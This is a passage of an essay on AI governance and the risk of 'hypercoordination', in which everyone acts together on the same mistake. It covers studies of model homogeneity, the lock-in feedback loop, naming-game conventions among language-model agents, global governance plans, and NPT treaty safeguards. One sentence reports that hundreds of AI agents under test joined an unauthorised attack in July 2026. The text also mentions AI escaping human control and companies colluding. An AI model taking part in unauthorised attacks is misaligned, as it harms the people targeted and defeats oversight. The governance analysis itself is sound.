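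In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of the answers, weaving in only 3%, and many rarer images. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect how people write.

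Neither study compared the models with people. Kim and colleagues quote one that did, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's answers were. Some loss of variety therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Findings about metaphors are also weak evidence about policy advice, and models that all describe time as a river are not making a shared mistake.

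### When models learn from the people they advise

Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, and users have often taken their views from earlier models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can make a whole population confident of something false.

The harbour can illustrate their formal model. Each of the forty skippers counts young fish every week to estimate how the stock is doing. The counts are noisy but right on average. Each skipper reports an overall opinion to an AI adviser, which combines the forty opinions and sends back the result. The skippers treat this result as independent evidence, although it consists largely of their own opinions.

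Suppose the adviser gives each of the 40 skippers' opinions a tenth of the weight that the skipper's stated confidence would justify, and the skippers discount the adviser's opinion in the same way. If every skipper starts with one unit of confidence, the adviser's opinion adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4 units to each skipper's confidence. The next round adds 0.16 units, and the additions keep shrinking toward zero. The skippers end up overconfident, but new counts still bring them to the truth.

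If the weights are 0.2 instead, one unit comes back as 1.6 units, then 2.56, then about 4.1. Each week's fish count adds the same amount of new evidence, but the influence of the early counts keeps growing as they are repeated, so later counts never outweigh the early errors. In general, for a group of N − 1 people and one AI adviser, where λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to people and λ₂ is the weight they give to the adviser, the group is certain to reach the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and certain to miss it if the product is larger. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both weights are above 0.1.

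Unlike people in an information cascade, the skippers keep collecting evidence and passing it on, but they count the old evidence again and again.

Whether the threshold is easy to cross depends on how the adviser combines opinions. If it averages them, so that forty opinions together carry no more weight than one, then λ₁ is 1/40 and the product is λ₂. In that case, the group reaches the truth unless people trust the adviser more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also mention forces outside their model that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and training methods that don't rely on human opinion.

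They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by the same small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether a shrinking population is good for the young. Over many rounds, they consulted an "authority" that claimed expertise but took its views from the agents. On every topic, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps and ended almost unanimous.

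The simulation shows that the loop can remove disagreement, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave. One model played all the agents and the authority, and the agents had instructions on how much to trust the authority and received no new facts. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the simulation couldn't show that the final view was false.

Qiu and colleagues studied about 840,000 real conversations from a website that gave people access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, mainly those about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

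They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three. A gradual change, such as a slow shift in who used the website, would not explain sudden turns on those dates. Among the most active users, six measures of variety all suggested a lasting decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

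Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version of a chatbot may answer differently and so prompt different replies, even if its developer never trained it on users' messages. Messages that cover fewer topics also don't necessarily mean that people hold fewer beliefs, let alone that those beliefs are false. The formal model shows that the loop could lock in an error, but nobody has yet shown this happening in the real world.

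### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can also coordinate with one another without any person planning it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play a naming game in groups of 24. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

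Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by round 15, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference on their first move.

Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias by giving the agents only two letters to choose from. With one of the models, agents with a certain history of two failed matches picked M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time. Such small differences can build up as agents respond to one another. A developer who tested each agent alone, before it had any history, would not find them.

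Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter, and once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested this with twelve models. Among people, a committed minority of 21–25% is enough to change a convention. Two models needed 20% and five needed 30% or more, while in two others no minority the researchers tried could overturn the convention.

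One letter is as good as another, so none of these groups made a mistake. The experiments also rewarded agents for matching. A person running such a group could clear its memory and start again, but resetting would be harder if the agents belonged to thousands of different companies. Agents can also act together on more serious matters. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents being tested joined an attack that nobody had authorised.

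### Cheaper deals and closer monitoring

People could also use AI agents to coordinate deliberately. Proponents of coordination technology have sketched how this might work in a negotiation. Each party would tell an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would communicate through a neutral mediator, which could use each side's private information to find a deal without revealing that information to the other side. Each delegate would then return to its party with a proposal and explain the trade-offs.

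If the parties later disagreed about the deal, an AI arbitrator could collect the records, question both sides and explain its ruling. It might also release money the parties had set aside. The parties could appeal to a human. If a deal involved secrets, a trusted AI monitor could inspect one side's confidential files and tell the other side only whether the inspected side was keeping its promise.

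Current systems are not good enough for high-stakes uses. Developers can't yet make them secure enough or prove that they are neutral. Arbitrators would also have to judge conflicting evidence about events they could not observe. Even with a perfect mediator, a party could sometimes get a better deal by lying about what it wants.

The proponents also name serious harms. Firms could fix prices, AI companies could collude against the public, and a small group could plot a coup. Confidential tools are especially dangerous because they can hide such plans. The proponents still expect some versions to do more good than harm, though they aren't sure which designs would be best. They argue that better deals could prevent wars and let AI developers slow down together when none would dare to alone, and that the rest of society could use these tools to organise against people who abuse them.

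This is a reasonable answer to the danger of plotters, who know what they want and can expect opposition, but it is less reassuring about a sincere mistake, which nobody is organising against. Suppose each of the forty skippers has a 5% chance every year of quietly breaking the size rule. There is then an 87% chance that at least one does, and his catch may show the others that the rule is wrong. If an AI monitor cuts each skipper's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone breaks the rule falls to about 4%. Better enforcement would therefore also remove most of the accidental comparisons that could reveal the mistake.

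The same tools could also help people leave a bad plan. Seventeen skippers had to promise one another to change nets before any of them would gain by it. An AI mediator could collect such promises privately and announce them only once there were enough. It could also ask skippers privately whether they doubted the size rule and report only the total. But a group would have to ask for this, and a group that believes in its plan has little reason to. If every negotiation used mediators built on similar models, the mediators might also overlook the same good options.

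### Could models widen people's choices?

Models may also give people more options. Someone who would once have asked two colleagues for advice can now get twenty suggestions from a model in a minute. The rise in variety among GPT-3.5 users is some evidence for this, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use a versatile tool better.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often models give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test the quality of the answers. A ministry that asks for unusual proposals may therefore get fewer copies of the obvious one without getting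 many new ones.

Competition between developers helps too. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Voting didn't reveal which answer was right, but checking the answers against the law might have.

However, using a model from a different developer may not make errors much more independent. In Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. When models interact, one model's habits may also replace the others'. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention took over.

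People who don't use models could provide a comparison, but they may be getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect people's own answers to three requests, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

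## Which plans for governing AI globally carry this risk?

To judge how close a plan comes to hypercoordination, it helps to ask what the parties coordinate on, who can change the plan, whether anyone remains free to do something different so that the others have a comparison, and what a party loses by leaving. In the harbour, the skippers agreed on one way of fishing and could change it by a vote, but no boat within reach fished differently, and a skipper who broke the rule lost his berth.

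The table puts these questions to five plans for governing advanced AI, assuming that each works as its supporters intend.

| Plan | What the parties coordinate on | Who can change it | Comparison cases that survive | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced global halt | Not building AI above a limit | The member states | Only systems below the limit | Sanctions, perhaps force |
| One joint international project | A ban on all other projects, and one way of building AI | The member states | Only rival teams inside the project | No access to the best AI |
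| One national project that controls the rest | Nothing, since one state decides | That state's government | None, once it succeeds | Nobody else can leave |
| Several developers under shared minimum rules | A minimum of tests and safeguards | Legislatures | Developers and states that do more than the minimum | Penalties or a blocked model |
| Voluntary coordination among companies | Whatever the companies promise | Each company | Every company that acts differently | Some loss of reputation |

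A plan that does badly on these questions may still be the right one. If a single developer's mistake could harm everybody, as in the unilateralist's curse, the world may have to accept a rule without exceptions, even though the rule could be wrong.

### A halt with an off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch" for AI, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They expect this to lead to a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to believe work can resume without a catastrophe. That could take decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon.

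An off switch is a much smaller commitment than a halt, because states could learn to count AI chips and inspect data centres without ever ordering anyone to stop. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want this ability, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

MIRI followed this in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system and track AI chips to check that members comply. The treaty would also ban some research, including work that advances towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's AI.

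The research ban follows from the cap on computation. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times the permitted amount today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. The system will fit under the cap in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or stop people from finding better methods. Either way, enforcement has to expand over time, from a few giant data centres to smaller ones and to what researchers may study.

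Supporters argue that a halt keeps options open because it can be lifted later, while building a superintelligence that no one can control can't be undone. Critics reply that enforcement may continue after it is no longer needed. Britain introduced identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939 and kept them until 1952, seven years after the war ended. A halt would have no event like the end of a war to signal that it should be lifted. Someone would have to decide when researchers know enough to resume, without seeing how any system above the cap behaves.

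A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that waiting would cut this to 5% (both numbers are invented). If a permanent halt would be as bad as the catastrophe, halting is worth it only if the chance of the halt becoming permanent is below about 5%. If a permanent halt would be only a fifth as bad, that threshold rises to about 33%. People who think a world without superintelligence could still be a good one should therefore worry much less that a halt will become permanent. The calculation changes again if the people enforcing the halt might use their powers to rule in other ways.

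In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by democracies alone, but it is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which would also bind China, unless a member could cheat undetected.

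Barnett and Scher rated four possible futures by how much of each major risk they carry. In the "light-touch" future, companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In the "threat of sabotage" future, states have no treaty, but development is slow because they threaten to damage one another's AI projects.

| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
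| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two people who made these judgements favour a halt, but they rate its lock-in risk no lower than that of leaving companies mostly alone. Their case for a halt is that it reduces the other dangers.

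Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. But an ordinary law can be easier to undo than a temporary treaty, because a later Congress could repeal it without asking any other country.

### One project for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits of the advanced systems. Companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this.

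A joint project needs the same enforcement as a halt, and it also relies on the consortium choosing a good way to train its systems. A mistaken halt deprives people of years of benefits, but a consortium that chooses a bad training method may build the dangerous system itself, with no independent laboratory to notice the flaw. The main argument for a joint project is that without rivals it has no reason to hurry, so it can test each system for as long as it likes.

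A single project can still include some independent work. People who want a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. CERN had two separate teams look for the Higgs boson with different detectors, and in 2012 both reported a new particle. But the teams shared one accelerator, so neither could have revealed a fault in the whole approach.

A state that quit the consortium would lose access to the most capable AI in the world and would still be forbidden to build its own. So a member that doubted the training method would probably stay and keep arguing.

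### One country in control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running a project to build superintelligence, because no start-up could protect or handle it. He wanted the United States and its allies to stay far enough ahead of China that they could slow down for safety. Other countries would later share the benefits if they accepted the arrangement.

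Barnett and Scher describe a version in which the United States gains unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI systems, and preventing anyone inside the government from seizing power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have about a 48% chance of meeting all seven (0.9⁷).

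This plan counts as centralised control because the other countries never agree to anything. During the race, rival states build AI in their own ways, which gives the world plenty of cases to compare. If the project succeeds, those cases disappear. The winner would then be the singleton Bostrom described, and outsiders would find it very hard to challenge any mistaken goal its government held. American voters might still correct it, as long as the people who controlled the AI continued to hold fair elections.

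### Would several projects be safer than one?

A milder proposal would merge the leading American and allied projects without trying to control the rest of the world. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rivals with similar AI to limit what it did, and the government would have no other supplier if it behaved badly.

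They were less sure about the other effects. Merging would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between countries. It might bring in the government's best security experts, but it would also give spies one obvious target.

Critics of having several projects object that the projects would race each other. Suppose each of five projects has a 2% chance of causing a disaster for everyone, and there is also a 2% chance that a small group uses AI to seize power. Merging the projects would leave a single 2% chance of disaster, but suppose it also raised the chance that a small group seizes power to 10%.

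| Arrangement | Chance of disaster | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Five projects | 9.6% | 2% | 11.4% |
| Five projects, with racing that doubles each one's risk | 18.5% | 2% | 20.1% |

With these invented numbers, the two arrangements are almost equally dangerous unless racing makes the projects careless. Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on how much haste competition causes, and on whether rules can reduce that haste while the projects stay separate.

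### Several developers under shared rules

Amodei's essay proposes such rules. He wants American legislation to cover every company whose AI is at or near the leading edge. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before they release it.
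- A government agency or an approved outside body would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Models that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

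The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with no human involvement. It would hardly affect the industry at today's speed but would matter a great deal if development accelerated. If a new generation takes a year, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a sixth. If AI researchers could produce a new generation every 30 days, the wait would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to four, and a 90-day wait would cut it to three. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models, which would still allow about eight. (These figures assume that nothing else speeds up the work during the wait.)

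Shared rules that set only a minimum still allow many comparisons, because one company can do much more than required and show the others whether it helps. Amodei would also let individual American states pass stricter laws in many areas. If a federal law overrode state laws, the minimum would become the only rule, and nobody could compare it with a stricter one. But comparing companies or states can't show whether something the shared rules forbid would have been safe.

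Companies under the same rules could still make the same mistake if they rely on the same measure. In *AI #197*, a weekly review of AI news, thezvi notes that OpenAI published its base models' perplexity over time and suggested that this measure could help to pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. But a base model has been through only the first stage of training, and later training can make a model far more capable without changing its base model's score. If every regulator watched perplexity, they could all miss a growing risk.

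Amodei's critics mostly think that his plan does too little. Casar responded that laws are better than blog posts and that slowing down is not enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, the same blogger objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to lead by example, which pushes the others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead accelerates the whole field and that Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage the tension.

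### Promises among companies

Amodei also thinks companies can raise one another's standards without any law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

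Such a practice spreads because companies want to hire good people, so any of them can drop it if it stops being useful. But as thezvi points out, a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to fit in, and the other companies will then overestimate how much recruits care about it. This is a small-scale example of what Kuran calls preference falsification. Several companies might adopt a practice that does nothing for safety, each taking the others' interest as a sign of its value.

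Voluntary promises have the opposite weakness when the practice is useful but expensive. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same capability without them. This is understandable, since a company may fear falling behind without making AI any safer. But if every company had the same clause, one developer that reached the capability without the safeguards could release all the others from their promises.

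### Should one institution govern AI?

All these plans raise the older question of how much power to give a single international body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for answers in the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) governs most world trade, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

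| Case | What happened | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | It made common trade rules effective worldwide | One institution |
| Environmental treaties | Countries must pay to attend, monitor and report to many overlapping bodies, which is hardest for poor ones | One institution |
| Tariff talks | 19 countries agreed cuts of 26% in 8 months in 1947, but 125 parties took 91 months to agree cuts of 38% from 1986 | Several institutions |
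| International Labour Organization | It had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s | Several institutions |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Negotiators weakened it so that the United States could join | Several institutions |
| Landmines | Campaigners moved to a new forum and obtained a ban | Several institutions |

The Paris case shows that, in general, it is hard for an agreement to have both strict rules and many members. Cihon and colleagues suspect that a central AI body would have to choose between having any force and including everyone. Powerful countries might accept a few narrow treaties, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons, even if they would reject a comprehensive one.

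Governments and companies can also exploit a system with several institutions by choosing the one that suits them. Rich countries resisted efforts to address trade in intellectual property at a UN body where developing countries had more influence. They moved the issue first to another UN agency and then to the WTO. AI companies might similarly take part only in the forums they find easiest to deal with.

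One example used to argue for centralisation also looks like a warning about hypercoordination. The Montreal Protocol, which saved the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These don't damage the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took more than twenty-five years to agree to phase them down. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of any authority over both ozone and climate. That is reasonable, since such a body might have seen the problem sooner, but the side effect also spread almost everywhere because the treaty got almost every country to act together. The treaty was still good for the climate overall, because the chemicals it phased out are generally even more potent greenhouse gases than their replacements.

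The WTO's influence has a similar drawback. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators of environmental treaties avoided discussing trade measures because they feared a conflict with WTO rules. A powerful AI body could likewise discourage experiments it had never banned, because governments feared it might object.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters more than the degree of centralisation. A capable, adaptable institution with a manageable mandate could do a lot of good, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A bad institution might fail publicly and discredit later proposals, or survive without achieving anything and block better efforts. In 2020 they recommended watching whether existing bodies learned to work together before deciding whether to centralise.

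### The case for many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied what she called polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes make their own decisions but take account of one another. In the 1970s she compared police forces around Indianapolis and found that small suburban forces often served their residents better than the city's large one. The small forces could still share a crime laboratory, which would have been wasteful to duplicate. The fishers of Alanya, who rotated their fishing spots, are another of her cases.

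For AI, this would mean cities, states, countries, professional bodies and treaty organisations each regulating part of the problem. The main arguments in favour, as Cihon and colleagues report them, are that authorities can start acting at once instead of waiting for a global deal, and can try different policies and learn from the results. Like the ten states that decided separately, they are also unlikely to all be wrong at once, provided they judge independently.

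But separate institutions often copy one another. The Montreal Protocol took its system of targets and timetables from an earlier treaty on air pollution. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change copied Montreal, and most countries still frame their climate pledges the same way. This approach may or may not suit climate change, but governments had little experience with any other. AI regulators in twenty countries could be just as alike if they hired the same few experts and used the same tests.

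A world of overlapping authorities is also poorly suited to dangers that cross borders. A bad police force in a suburb mostly harms the people who live there, but a bad AI regulator in one country can let a company build a system that endangers everyone. Ostrom's approach therefore works best for questions like how schools, hospitals and courts should use AI, where a mistake does mostly local harm and neighbours can learn from it. For the most dangerous systems, it would need at least a few rules that every authority enforced.

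Cihon and colleagues doubt that a free market of institutions would work well for AI, because a few countries and companies control most of the computing power and expertise. That concentration would also make a central body easier to set up, since it would have only a few places to inspect.

### How much coordination is there in December 2026?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories say the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One signatory adds that a bad implementation could make things worse.

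On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that audits go to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January. Each will also aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

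In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about their differences.

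Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI safety, but Bessent said only that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or penalties. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

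A binding global agreement looks distant. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, though his proposals have mostly concerned sharing AI with developing countries. Within the United States, legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but the White House may oppose them.

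The companies have gone somewhat further on their own. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it can improve security and alignment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also praises competition for preventing a concentration of power. Meanwhile, OpenAI has released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

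These arrangements are far from hypercoordination. The parties have agreed on auditors, a hotline and a principle about weapons, but any of them could withdraw with few consequences, and companies and countries still do very different things. A more immediate problem is that they might fail to act together in an emergency. Mengesha points out that companies have rules for when to hold back their own models but hardly any plans for responding jointly if prevention fails, so they might first discuss a joint response during the crisis itself. He suggests a public registry where companies and agencies state in advance what they would do in various scenarios. They could file different plans, which would preserve the comparison cases, and the registry would make gaps and overlaps visible.

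The leading developers are all trying to automate AI research. If that is a mistake, they are making it together, and a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to the rest. Competition has created this pressure to continue without any agreement between the companies. A worldwide rule could reduce it, because a company could then slow down without falling behind.

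## How can a global agreement be kept correctable?

The philosopher Karl Popper's general answer was piecemeal reform, in which reformers pick one evil, such as unemployment, change an institution that contributes to it, and check the results. He contrasted this with utopian reform, in which reformers design an ideal society and try to rebuild everything to match. He made this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he began writing partly because of the rise of fascism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

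Popper thought piecemeal reformers could learn from their mistakes and utopians mostly couldn't. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A plan for a whole society also needs a few powerful people to carry it out, and they tend to treat complaints as obstruction, although complaints are how they would learn that something had gone wrong. In Herzl Baruch's summary of the resulting test, a government may act on a theory provided that it can return to the earlier policy if events refute the theory.

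Small steps are little help with a problem like ozone depletion, which no country can solve alone. But a worldwide rule can still pass Popper's test of reversibility if people can discover that the rule is wrong and go back. Treaties have included several safeguards for this purpose, and each has weaknesses.

### Agree on what to avoid

Popper also thought that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. An agreement that only forbids something leaves its members free to pursue different aims. The Montreal Protocol, for example, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but governments and firms can choose how to keep food cold without them.

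The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains both prohibitions and promises. The nuclear powers agreed not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and the other members agreed not to make or acquire them. Members also promised in Article V (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*) to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals. The United States gave up on such projects in the 1970s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. The promise about explosions is now obsolete, but the prohibition on spreading nuclear weapons still matters to almost every government.

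However, a prohibition can itself be the mistake. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after it had enriched organised crime. Repeal let each state decide, and Mississippi stayed dry until 1966, so Americans could compare the two policies. A worldwide ban allows no such comparison, and its harms may be hard to see. If a ban prevents the invention of a medicine, patients won't know that it could have cured them. Bans can also push everyone towards the same substitute, as happened when hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced chemicals restricted under the Montreal Protocol. It is therefore safest to forbid only acts by which one party could harm everybody.

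### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date makes members decide again whether to keep an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever while other countries kept theirs. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes the compromise, under which a majority of members would decide, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

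In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty chose to extend it indefinitely, without a vote. This may well have been right, since repeated deadlines would have given every government a reason to prepare for the treaty's end. But the states without nuclear weapons lost their best opportunity to bargain over disarmament, and they can't easily get it back, because restoring the expiry date would require an amendment, which any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block.

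NPT members still hold a review conference about every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts three substantive final declarations from the first five conferences. The three most recent conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle in 2026 was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it and Iran rejected it. Because members try to decide by consensus, one dispute can block agreement on everything else.

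When reviews often end in deadlock, the default outcome matters a great deal. Suppose 60% of reviews end in deadlock and members make the right decision in 80% of the rest. If the treaty continues unless members end it, a mistaken treaty survives the review 68% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). If it lapses unless they renew it, a mistaken treaty survives only 8% of the time, but a sound one lapses 68% of the time. Automatic expiry therefore makes sense only if keeping a bad agreement would do more harm than losing a good one.

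### The right to leave

A member may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events were. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) argue that these conditions qualify the right to withdraw. But as Nielsen and Simpson explain, the departing state itself decides whether its reasons are sufficient, and the Security Council can review those reasons but can't veto the withdrawal.

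North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that members keep their promises, asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced its withdrawal, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It suspended the withdrawal that June, by its own count one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it used this to justify leaving with one day's notice, RFE/RL reported. It said at the time that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003), but it tested one in 2006.

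North Korea wanted to be free of inspections, not to show others a mistake it had found in the treaty. Requiring three months' notice of withdrawal is also weak protection, because members are allowed to build reactors and enrich uranium for civilian purposes. If a bomb takes ten years to build and the first nine look like a civilian programme, a state can complete those nine years as a member and then leave.

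Iran may be the next country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its parliament began reviewing a possible exit in March 2026, during a war that had started with American and Israeli air strikes. In Reuters' *Iranian Lawmakers Review Possibility of Leaving NPT* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman asks what benefit a treaty has when other countries deny Iran its rights under it and attack its nuclear facilities. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and were still debating withdrawal in November. Other governments can see this as a complaint about a broken bargain or as a step towards a bomb, and the treaty's exit clause gives them no way to find out which.

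A longer notice period would help, as would a rule that a departing state must keep under inspection everything it obtained as a member. Both would also make it harder for a state to leave when it has good reasons to.

### Changing the rules as evidence arrives

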